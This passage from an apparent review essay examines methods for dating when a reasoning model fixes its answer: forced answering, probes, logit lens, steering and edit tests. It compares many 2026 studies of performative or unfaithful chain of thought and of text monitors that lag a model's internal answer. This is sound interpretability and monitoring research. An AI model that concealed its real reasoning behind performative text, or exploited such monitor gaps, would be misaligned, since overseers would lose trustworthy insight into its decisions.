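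Its definition of commitment, unlike the settling point used above, requires the forced answer to be correct and to stay correct, so a trace that settles early on a wrong answer never counts as committed. In some comparisons, one version of the model answered from a trace that another version had written.

When an answer "stops changing" depends on what counts as a change. Datta and colleagues treat brief flips as local instability, so they accept a new answer only once it has held for a set number of consecutive steps. If that number is three, the wavering trace from the earlier table counts as never changing its answer, because its departure lasts only two steps, and its settling point moves from 4 to 0. It is hard to tell from the forced answers alone whether such a departure is noise or a real change in the model's answer.

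The spacing of checkpoints also affects how precisely we can date an answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studies wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. It checks which option leads at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the trace, and defines commitment as the first checkpoint from which the wrong option stays in the lead. By that definition, 33.8 per cent of the errors were settled by the midpoint. Some of these may have settled later than the assigned checkpoint, because an option could lose its lead and regain it between two checkpoints without being detected.

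A settling point can also be identified only afterward. At k = 3 in the pens trace, nobody could know that the forced answer would not change again. Zhang and colleagues report that simple rules for detecting commitment while the model is still writing can stop too early, although calibrated rules worked in controlled tasks.

#### Decodable from activations

Zhang and colleagues define commitment without a probe and then ask whether a probe can recover it. In their main task, Qwen3-4B has to say whether the sum of four numbers is even, and its verdict comes only on the fifth line of its response. At each token they compute how strongly the model prefers one verdict to the other:

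δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Here p is the probability that the next text is a given verdict in a specified wording. The model counts as committed at the first token where δ favours its eventual verdict by at least 2, if the preference doesn't reverse before the verdict appears. When yes and no are the only choices, a margin of 2 gives the preferred verdict a probability of about 0.88.

In this task, the verdict became readable at about the 43rd token, and the model committed to it about 17 tokens earlier on average. Changing the threshold would shift this commitment point, and changing the wording of the verdicts might too, since δ is a preference between particular phrases.

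A linear probe recovered δ with a correlation of about 0.95 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same format. The correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44 when they trained it on other formats and tested it on reworded prompts. A probe trained on several formats together did well, so the information was still there. "Decodable at k = 2" therefore means decodable by a particular probe with particular training, and a failed probe doesn't show that the model has no answer yet.

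The researchers also pushed the model's activations in a direction that should change δ. The preference moved slightly, but the verdicts the model then wrote did not reliably flip. The researchers conclude that their measure tracks a preference, but that they have not shown that this preference controls the answer.

#### Stated in the text

Even the written answer can have more than one possible date. The pens trace gives the price at x₄ and the letter at x₆, and longer traces may offer several candidate answers before the final one. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a sentence that offers a candidate answer an answer proposal. The sentence must contain an answer value, and it must be plausible that the model could stop within the next couple of sentences. A language model finds these sentences in the trace. The first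 and last proposals can be far apart, so a researcher has to say which one counts.

Searching for the answer as a string can also mislead. In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B has to find the minimum of an expression. Its second step derives an inequality that ends in 16, and its third concludes that the minimum is 16. Li and colleagues read the model's internal state with the logit lens, which turns the activations of an intermediate layer into probabilities over output words. The probability of the answer was 0.00 at the second step, although 16 already appeared there, and 1.00 at the third.

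They interpret this as an internal commitment that appeared only when the text stated the answer. But the number 16 had already appeared in the second step, as the bound of an inequality. A string search would date the written answer to that step, before the lens showed anything, while a human reader would probably choose the third. Li and colleagues suggest that the lens may detect readiness to write the answer's token but miss the knowledge needed to derive the answer.

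#### Beyond the reach of edits

Editing the text after an apparent commitment point tests a stronger meaning of "fixed". Scalena and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics problems. Their commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence, which again differs from the settling point defined above. They altered a fixed share of the numbers by between one and five, either after the boundary with the whole trace in place, or before it with the rest of the trace removed. The figures show how often the model still gave its original answer:

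| Numbers altered | Edits before the boundary | Edits after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more than the text after it. Scalena and colleagues go further and conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer. Their conclusion fits the result for light corruption better than the one for heavy corruption, where 28 per cent of the answers changed even though the text up to the boundary was intact.

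The answers in this set of problems are whole numbers, so some of those changes may have happened because an edit altered the stated answer itself and the model copied the altered figure. The original later steps might then have contributed nothing to the answer. Even so, the answer could still change after the boundary, and a monitor that treated the answer as fixed at that point would be wrong in these cases.

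The point at which an answer is "beyond the reach of edits" also depends on which edits the experimenter tries. Changing a number by one is a mild edit compared with replacing the last step with a different answer. This date has a definite value only if the experimenter states the set of edits.

### When a verdict on the whole trace is enough

Many decisions don't require knowing when the answer was fixed. Lanham and colleagues wanted to know for which tasks and model sizes the written reasoning affects the answer. An average over whole traces is enough for this, provided accuracy doesn't distort the comparison. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' comparison of prompting methods is similar, since a developer choosing between two methods mainly needs to know which one makes the model depend more on its written reasoning.

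A monitor that has to block or release a complete response can also work with a single label. A reviewer who uses a detector like METR's to check whether a model solved a problem honestly doesn't need to know at which step the model adopted a clue. Hint tests can likewise support a claim that a model doesn't mention a certain kind of influence, but not a claim about when that influence took effect.

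A verdict on the whole trace is not enough for someone who has to treat parts of it differently. A developer who wants to save computation by stopping the model once its answer has settled needs to know where in the trace that happens. So does a reader who wants to know whether a passage of apparent doubt came while the answer was still open. Li and colleagues warn that systems that reward individual steps during training may reward fluent text written after the model has committed to an answer, and a verdict on the whole trace can't show which steps those are.

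Finding when the answer was fixed takes more computation than judging the whole response. Comparing answers with and without a trace takes one extra forced answer, while dating the answer in a trace of 200 sentences takes up to 201. Scalena and colleagues consider this too much computation for practical use on new traces. A developer could screen all responses with a whole-response verdict and then date only the suspicious ones, but any trace that the screening wrongly cleared would remain undated.

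## Reading the answer at each point of the trace

Forced answering and probes can both date an answer if researchers keep a separate curve for every trace. Datta and colleagues treat the forced answers of one trace as a sequence from a₀ to aₙ and look for the last switch in it:

t* = the largest i for which aᵢ ≠ aᵢ₊₁

The settling point is the next cut, t* + 1, which is k = 3 in the six-step pens trace. If the forced answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention and the answer counts as settled at k = 0.

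In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the forced answer changed in only 32 per cent of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last switch, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Datta and colleagues conclude that the answer is usually fixed from the earliest stages. That average of 32 per cent is low partly because one task was choosing a software tool, where the answer hardly ever changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half the traces contained a switch, even after the researchers smoothed out brief flips.

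These figures depend on a single readout, the forced answer, which shows only what the model outputs when interrupted. It helps to also read the same trace in other ways, without interrupting the model.

### Three readings of the same trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues take three readings at the same points of the same traces. Their main models are DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The questions have four options and come from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. Each reading tries to predict the letter that the model will eventually choose, whether or not it is correct:

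- forced answer: the experimenters end the reasoning, begin the answer on the model's behalf and read off the probabilities of the four letters
- attention probe: a small classifier predicts the letter from one layer's activations for all the tokens so far
- monitor: another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the text so far and names the option that the writer seems to be heading for

The monitor is instructed not to solve the question itself and to return "N/A" if the text shows no clear leaning. If the probe or forced answering identifies the final letter well before the monitor does, the model had an answer that its text had not yet revealed. Boppana and colleagues call the text in between performative. The size of the gap depends partly on how clear a leaning the monitor requires before it names an answer.

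The usual kind of probe is linear and reads the activations at one token. On R1's MMLU traces, such a probe predicted the final letter only 31.85 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions, when chance was about 28 per cent. The attention probe managed 87.98 per cent. The likely reason is that a long trace doesn't carry the answer at every token. The model may settle on an option at one word and then write a hundred more whose activations have little to do with it, because it can always look back at the word that matters. An attention probe can look back too. In its simplest form it learns a vector q, gives each token j a weight based on that token's activations hⱼ, and classifies the weighted average:

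weight of token j = exp(q · hⱼ) / (sum of exp(q · hᵢ) over all tokens i so far)

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Boppana and colleagues tuned the training settings for the attention probe and reused them for the linear probe. These settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe itself scored about 25.5 per cent when the learning rate was a hundred times smaller.

A probe could also be working out the answer itself instead of reading it. An attention probe trained on random labels as a check scored 28.24 per cent. This control proves little, because a probe that has learned random labels would fail on new questions however much it could compute. Better evidence is that a probe trained only on MMLU predicted R1's answers on GPQA 67.8 per cent of the time. A small classifier is unlikely to have learned graduate-level science from general exam questions.

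On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final letter with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the monitor could not until later. On GPQA, the accuracy of all three rose gradually. For one MMLU question, about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 per cent before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same.

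The other question is about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent. At step 38, R1's text mentioned the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe changed to another option. The curve dates this change to within a few steps and shows that a reading of 90 per cent isn't always final.

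### The performativity rate

To compare benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues reduce the curves to a performativity rate. They divide the traces into bins of 5 per cent of their length, plot each method's accuracy, smooth the curve with a quadratic fit, and find its slope in each bin. The rate is the average difference between the slopes:

rate = |average slope for the probe − average slope for the monitor|

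Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over the trace and the monitor's rises from 0.15 to 0.90. Their average slopes, per full trace, are 0.10 and 0.75, so the rate, which is the difference between them, is 0.65. A second version uses forced answers instead of the probe.

| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
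| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, R1 mostly had its answer before the text revealed it, while on GPQA the text and the internal readings improved at the same pace. Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1's reasoning on GPQA is genuine. For GPT-OSS, the rate of performative reasoning on GPQA, the harder benchmark, is still about half the rate on MMLU.

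A rate near zero doesn't guarantee open reasoning. If the probe improved from 0.50 to 0.90 and the monitor from 0.10 to 0.50, the rate would be zero even though the text lagged the probe by 40 points throughout. A more detailed comparison on GPQA shows that the probe or the forced answer already matched R1's final letter in about 60 per cent of cases, although the caption to the curves describes all three methods as starting around chance. At least one of two independent random guesses would match about 44 per cent of the time, so R1 probably had some early leaning on the hard questions too. The rate also averages over a whole benchmark, so it loses the timing that the curves show.

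### Model size, second thoughts and early exit

The probes' early success on MMLU depended on model size. In the smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. Whether a question is easy or hard therefore depends on the model. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the smaller models, although it closed faster over the trace in R1.

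In the 14B and 32B distilled models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace while the probes became more accurate. Boppana and colleagues suspect that a forced answer can depend too heavily on what the model is computing at that moment. A model interrupted while considering option B may answer B, even if it would have rejected B two sentences later.

They also tested whether apparent doubt is genuine. Gemini marked the steps where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These traces contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This supports the view that these moments tend to accompany real uncertainty, but the abstract overstates the result by saying they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.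 The published rates imply that roughly 15 per cent of them came in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 per cent.

The timing of reconsiderations within a trace is less clear. In R1's MMLU traces, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA, differed for GPT-OSS, and changed with the length of the window. A reader therefore can't treat a written "wait" as the moment the model's answer changed. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the model's answer had settled as before.

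If the probe's confidence is reliable, a system can stop writing once that confidence is high enough. On MMLU, stopping R1 when the probe reached 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80 per cent saved half the tokens and also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* gives different savings, up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA, so any figure for savings should be reported with its threshold and the accuracy lost.

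### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues look for a jump in confidence instead of the last change of answer. Write pᵢ for the probability that a model gives its eventual answer when forced to respond after sentence i. Their commitment boundary i* follows from the rise at each sentence:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the sentence i with the largest Δᵢ

If the probabilities were 0.20, 0.25, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 at cuts 0 to 4, the rises would be 0.05, 0.65, 0.05 and 0.03, and the boundary would be the second sentence.

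Every rising curve has a largest step, so finding one doesn't prove that the model committed suddenly. The evidence for suddenness comes from 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote on competition mathematics. The largest step was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest, and most readings were close to either the level without reasoning or the level after the full trace. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which slightly favors this result.

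The boundary's position varied widely between models. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Up to 87 per cent of a model's tokens therefore came after the boundary. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer.

Epiphenomenal text is not necessarily performative in Boppana and colleagues' sense. In the pens question, the boundary might fall at 7 × £3 = £21, where the text openly states the result, and the sentences after it could be a real check that finds no mistake. We would expect a sharp jump when a trace states its result. The 87 per cent measures how much text came late, and some of that text may not have concealed anything.

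Before the boundary, many traces contain what Scalena and colleagues call mid-guesses, points where the model is confident in an answer that it later abandons. On the competition problems, traces from gpt-oss-20b averaged 688 tokens with a mid-guess and 306 without one. Independent traces for the same problem also tended to pass through the same wrong answers. This suggests the text before the boundary records a real search, at least when the model needs reasoning to get the question right.

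Scalena and colleagues report that the boundary depends more on the model family than on difficulty, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. But their sample cannot show the full effect of difficulty, because it leaves out the questions that a model can answer without reasoning. Those questions are the ones that make reasoning on MMLU look so performative.

#### What an interruption adds

Scalena and colleagues call the words that elicit a forced answer "a soft intervention", because the model might otherwise have gone on deliberating. This prompt may also make the model start a new calculation. The procedure allows up to 64 tokens for the answer, and Gemma sometimes used them to calculate, writing 21 + 56 − 7 = 70 in place of the answer. A correct response then shows that the model could finish the sum from that point, but not that it already had the result.

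Forced answering can date an answer too early, because the model may work it out while responding. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* limits this problem by allowing only 16 tokens at intermediate cuts and excluding responses that resume the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues read a single letter, but even that requires the model to process the prompt through all its layers, which is enough for some arithmetic.

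Another method lets the model keep writing instead of interrupting it. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cuts a trace, samples continuations from that point, and defines commitment as the share that end in the original final answer. The median share first reached 90 per cent between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the size of the problem. The method suits problems with many valid solutions, like those in the study. On a sum with one correct result, nearly all of a competent model's continuations would agree from the start, even if the model had not begun to add.

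#### Stopping at the boundary

To avoid forcing an answer after every sentence, Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the boundary while the model writes. On the competition problems, the probes identified the exact sentence in only 27 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 4 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. In the rest, they usually fired later. A late signal still saves tokens, but it doesn't date the answer accurately.

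Stopping this way shortens reasoning by up to 55 per cent according to the abstract, but 35 per cent according to the conclusion. The detailed results contain both figures, 35 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 55 per cent for Gemma. Stopping early sometimes lowers accuracy appreciably. The quickest stopping rule saved 39 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's tokens but kept only 89 per cent of its accuracy, while a more cautious rule saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent for a saving of only 6 per cent. The probes are also trained on labels produced by forced answering, so they learn its errors.

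### The first correct answer

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use forced answering to train models to stop sooner. For a trace of T steps, they define the commitment point c as the first step after which the forced answer is correct, and treat every later step as performative:

performative ratio = (T − c) / (T − 1)

This definition differs from a settling point in two ways. It compares the forced answer with the answer key instead of with the model's own final answer, and it stops looking after the first match. Either difference can produce a strange result when the model changes its mind. Here are three invented six-step traces for the pens question, where C is correct:

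| Forced answers after steps 1 to 6 | First correct answer | Answer settles at | Performative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, C, C, C, C | step 1 | step 3 | 100% |
| C, C, D, D, D, D | step 1 | step 3 | 100% |
| D, D, D, D, D, D | never | step 1 | 0% |

In the first trace, the definition treats steps 2 and 3 as theatre, although the answer changed at both. In the second, it also treats as theatre the step that led the model to its final, wrong answer. In the third, the model never changed its answer, yet the ratio is zero, because Parekh and Goyal assign zero whenever no forced answer is correct. They say that a zero assigned this way doesn't mean the trace is faithful.

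Parekh and Goyal claim that their definition preserves self-correction "by construction". In their example, a school mathematics problem, the model first answers 1,200, then subtracts the reach of a dragon's fire and corrects the answer to 200. The definition preserves this correction because it comes before the first correct answer. It does not preserve doubts raised after that point, whether the model then confirms the correct answer or abandons it.

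An early match can also be luck. A model that guesses at random among four options at five successive cuts will pick the correct one at least once about 76 per cent of the time. The brief flips that Datta and colleagues counted suggest that chance matches are common enough to matter on multiple-choice questions.

Parekh and Goyal build a reward on this definition. They train a probe to recognise steps after the commitment point, and correct responses with a high probe score earn no reward during reinforcement learning. On programming problems, the share of responses that the probe marked as performative fell from 26.7 to 7.6 per cent. A separate judge, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 73 per cent of the new responses faithful, compared with 49 per cent. Accuracy at the end of training was 18.3 per cent instead of 21.4, a difference of about four problems out of 131, which could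 easily be due to chance. It would take a larger test to find out whether this reward also discourages useful double-checking.

"Performative" evidently means different things in different studies. In Parekh and Goyal's study, only 1.6 per cent of the MMLU-Redux responses from a 7B model with ordinary training were marked as performative, while *Reasoning Theater* found R1's reasoning on the same benchmark largely performative. The two studies used different measures as well as different models.

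### Answers that are readable before the trace begins

The earliest possible date for an answer is k = 0, before the model has written anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers at that point in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The four tasks, each with two possible answers, were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of some objects.

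Their probe reads only the last token before the trace, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They average the activations of questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and take the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The probe ranks a new question closer to "yes" the more its activations point in the direction w. The probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Single-token probes failed in *Reasoning Theater* but work here, probably because the token is always in the same place.

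The table gives unweighted averages over the five models. For the last column, Cox and colleagues replaced the traces of correctly answered questions with dots.

| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) | AUC before the trace | Answers that changed with dots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | −0.2 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 | 7 |
| Sport | 9.4 | 0.910 | 24 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.748 | 6 |

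On anachronisms, the probe detects the model's own answer rather than the true one. The smaller Gemma model was right only 77 per cent of the time, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that detected the true answer could not have scored so high, because it would have mispredicted the model's answer whenever the model was wrong.

On social norms and anachronisms, the probe and the dots both indicate that the answer was mostly there before the trace. Their results conflict elsewhere. Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.956 on the sport questions, yet 52 per cent of its answers changed when dots replaced the trace, so the answer the probe predicted was often not the one the model gave without the trace. On logical deduction, the probe did little better than guessing in three of the models, with AUCs of about 0.7, but dots changed at most 2 per cent of their answers. A linear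 probe's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that the model has no answer beforehand.

An answer that exists before the trace can still change because of it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with one containing a subtle mistake that implied the opposite answer, between 52 and 78 per cent of the anachronism answers changed, depending on the model. They describe such answers as held "defeasibly". The answer was available early but not fixed, because later text could still alter it.

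#### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the model's activations at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they added a vector of the same size in a random direction perpendicular to w. Adding the multiple of w changed the answer more often, especially in the two largest models.

The models often invented reasons for the new answer. After one push, a model that had correctly identified Lionel Messi as a footballer wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues use both patterns to argue that the push changed the answer and didn't simply damage the model's ability to reason. But in a random sample of 200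 classified traces, the judge labelled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so damage seems to have been common too.

Cox and colleagues applied the push to the tokens of the final answer as well as to the reasoning. Some answers may therefore have changed because the push favoured "yes" at the last moment rather than altering an earlier decision. They accept this and claim only that the direction is available before the trace and can influence the answer. Stopping the push just before the final answer would be a better test of early commitment.

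The same methods worked less well on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Its probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9, and even there steering had a negligible effect. An answer can evidently be easy to decode without being easy to change at the place where the probe found it. The model may have relied on something else, or this kind of steering may not work on it.

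### Answers that appear during the trace

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They gave nine open models chains of small sums, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. The models had seen three worked examples in the same format and solved nearly all the problems.

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They date a value to the first position where the best layer's probe is more than 90 per cent accurate. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B. The first row comes from a simpler problem that states a value outright, and the other rows come from the chain above.

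| Value | Sums needed | Best accuracy before the trace (%) | Best accuracy during the trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C = 1 + 2 | 1 | 50.6 | 100 |
| B = 2 + C | 2 | 22.6 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B | 3 | 18.1 | 100 |

Each value became readable at about the point where the trace stated it, usually a few tokens earlier. The probe never reached the threshold for sums that the answer didn't need, so the model seems not to have computed them in a readable form. When Kudo and colleagues altered the model's internal activations, changes in the part that covered the trace could alter the final answer, but changes in the part that covered the question did not.

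They call the traces faithful reflections of the model's internal computation. The experiments support the narrower claim that the models computed these answers while writing and depended on the later part of the trace. The 90 per cent threshold also obscures partial results, since values that needed one sum were already readable about half the time.

#### How difficulty reconciles the findings

Both studies tested Qwen 2.5 7B, so differences between models can't explain the contrast. Cox and colleagues predicted its verdicts on anachronisms almost perfectly before the trace, while Kudo and colleagues could read the result of a three-sum chain only 18 per cent of the time. The tasks make different demands. Noticing that a soldier at Iwo Jima could not have owned an iPhone mostly requires recalling two dates and comparing them. In the arithmetic, each sum depends on the result of another,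 and the model can run out of layers before it reaches the end. Korbak and colleagues describe this need to reason in the trace, and the arithmetic task is small enough to measure it.

"Difficulty" should therefore mean the number of dependent steps that a particular model can't complete while it reads the question. The accuracy gained from reasoning is only a rough guide to this number. Cox and colleagues found that reasoning helped about equally with sport and logical deduction, but the answers to the sport questions were much easier to read before the reasoning began. The sport questions mostly require a fact about a player, while the logic questions require the model to combine several clues. *Reasoning Theater* fits this account too. MMLU questions mainly require recall, while GPQA questions more often require several steps, and the 1.5B model needed its trace for questions that R1 could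 answer almost at once.

Most tasks probably lie between these extremes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's forced answer to forecasting questions matched its most common free answer on 67 per cent of the test set. Reasoning mainly made the model more confident in the leading candidate and improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that the answer was available early in the trace in under 5 per cent of cases and emerged gradually as the model wrote.

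Training can also shift when a model decides on its answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models decide more within the trace, which would explain the weaker results they found for GPT-OSS 20B. But Boppana and colleagues could decode the larger GPT-OSS 120B's answers to MMLU questions before it began to reason. The two studies differ in model size and task, so a fair test would give both models the same questions and use the same probe.

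## Comparing the hidden answer with the written one

*Reasoning Theater* compared a probe with a monitor's guess about where the text was heading. Li and colleagues instead check, at each step, whether the correct answer is readable inside the model and whether the text has stated it yet, and they count the steps where only one of these is true. They want to know when the answer arrived. Response-level verdicts can't show this, and scores for the importance of single steps don't measure it.

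### Two labels for every step

The hidden readings come from the logit lens, which extracts word probabilities from an intermediate layer. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what information is present at that layer, which may differ from what the model will output or what it uses internally.

Write pᵢ for the lens probability of the correct answer at step i. Li and colleagues give each step two yes-or-no labels:

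bᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is above 0.3, and 0 otherwise

tᵢ = 1 if the text has stated the answer by step i, and 0 otherwise

Two measures follow from the labels. Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of steps where they match, and the Convergence Timing Gap (CTG) is the number of steps by which the text trails the readout:

BCA = (number of steps with bᵢ = tᵢ) / n

CTG = (first step with tᵢ = 1) − (first step with bᵢ = 1)

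Here are invented readings for another six-step trace about Nina's pens:

| Step | Text | pᵢ | Readable? | Stated? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nina needs 40 pens | 0.10 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | A pack holds 6 and costs £3 | 0.60 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | Six packs hold only 36 pens | 0.61 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | So she needs a seventh pack | 0.85 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 7 × £3 = £21 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
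| 6 | The correct answer is (C) | 0.98 | yes | yes | yes |

The labels match at three of six steps, so BCA is 0.5. The answer becomes readable at step 2 and appears in the text at step 5, so CTG is 3. A negative CTG would mean that the answer appeared in the text before the lens detected it.

BCA does not correct for chance. A broken lens that never detected anything would match the text at steps 1 to 4 and score 0.67 on this trace, higher than the working lens. A poor readout can therefore produce a higher BCA than a good readout that detects a real gap between the model and its text.

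### Nine models and seven benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The other six were three pairs, each a Qwen2.5 model and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model of the same size and architecture. The benchmarks were MATH-500, PrOntoQA, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), ProsQA (route-finding through a network of invented categories), and two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, logical deduction and object tracking.

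The two labels agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average. Averages for individual pairs of model and benchmark ranged from about 4 to 92 per cent, so the overall figure describes few of them well.

The headline figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. When the researchers varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, they left out Gemma 3 27B and got an average BCA of about 56 per cent for the other eight models. Even if Gemma's labels had matched at every step, a plain average over all nine would be below 61 per cent, so the headline figure must come from a different weighting or partly different data.

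Changing the threshold moved the average by less than 0.3 percentage points, but it can matter much more for a single trace. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.3 in one of their examples. At 0.8, the answer in the pens trace becomes readable only at step 4, which cuts the gap from 3 to 1 and raises BCA from 0.50 to 0.83.

#### Five kinds of mismatch

The researchers sort the mismatches into five types:

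| Type | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature convergence | The readout passes the threshold at least two steps before the text states the answer | Readable at step 2, stated at step 6 |
| Contradictory states | Readout and text disagree with high confidence | The lens gives B a probability of 0.72 while the text endorses C |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability shifts sharply with no change in what the text has stated | A rise from 0.12 to 0.67 while the model substitutes a value into an equation |
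| Confabulated step | The labels disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02 | A probability of 0.97 from step 1, followed by ten more steps of correct arithmetic |
| Silent error correction | The labels disagree for a while and then agree again, with no written revision | Disagreement at steps 4 to 6, agreement at step 7 |

Confabulated steps made up 58.0 per cent of roughly 168,000 mismatches. The criterion for these steps doesn't depend on whether the text is true or relevant, although the name suggests invention. Step 3 of the pens trace meets the criterion even though "six packs hold only 36 pens" is a correct and useful part of the solution.

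The types also overlap heavily. The pens trace arguably meets all five criteria. Its gap of 3 is premature convergence, the jump at step 2 is hidden reasoning, and step 3 is confabulated. Steps 2 to 4 are contradictory states if a probability above 0.5 counts as high confidence, as it does in the paper's example. Because the disagreement ends at step 5 without a written revision, the trace meets the criterion for silent error correction, even though it contains no error. Across 12,004 responses, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the severity scores for contradictory states and premature convergence, and neither premature convergence nor silent error correction ever appeared alone. They therefore treat the types as related symptoms, not as five separate mechanisms.

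The comparison between the paired models is one of the better features of the design, but it is weaker because one step can satisfy several criteria. At 32B, confabulated steps fell from 57.6 per cent of mismatches in Qwen2.5 to 37.4 per cent in the distilled model, while contradictory states rose from 7.1 to 28.9 per cent. A monitor that looks only for padding might miss such a change. But some of the change may come from how the detectors divide up similar steps. Agreement changed little with training. It fell by 10.6 points at 32B, but by only 1.2 points with MMLU-Pro excluded, and it rose by 5.6 points at 14B.

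#### Agreement and early commitment

To show that BCA adds something to older tests, Li and colleagues compared it with their early commitment rate, which counts the responses where pᵢ passes the threshold by mid-trace. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.048 (p = 0.73). They conclude that BCA captures timing information that response-level early answering does not.

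They built the early commitment rate as an analogue of early answering, using the same lens probabilities as BCA. They did not cut traces and force answers for this comparison, so the result is not direct evidence about Lanham and colleagues' test. One would also expect a correlation near zero from the definitions. BCA is 1 whether an answer becomes readable and appears in the text at step 1 or does both at step 6, but commitment is early in the first case and late in the second. BCA measures whether the two events coincide, so finding out when either one happened requires the positions themselves.

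### Which answer the lens follows

The lens tracks the correct answer, whatever the model eventually says. Suppose the correct answer is £21, but the model settles on £24 before it writes anything and then defends that figure for six steps. The probability of £21 stays low throughout, so the readout never registers the model's early commitment. This problem affects a large share of the data. In the 35 combinations for which the researchers also measured accuracy without reasoning, the models answered correctly 68.6 per cent of the time with a trace, so nearly a third of those responses were wrong.

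Other studies avoid the problem. Scalena and colleagues compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer so that correctness doesn't affect the date. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how quickly probability concentrates on the eventual answer and, separately, how the probability of the correct answer changes. Li and colleagues could have done the same by running the lens on both answers.

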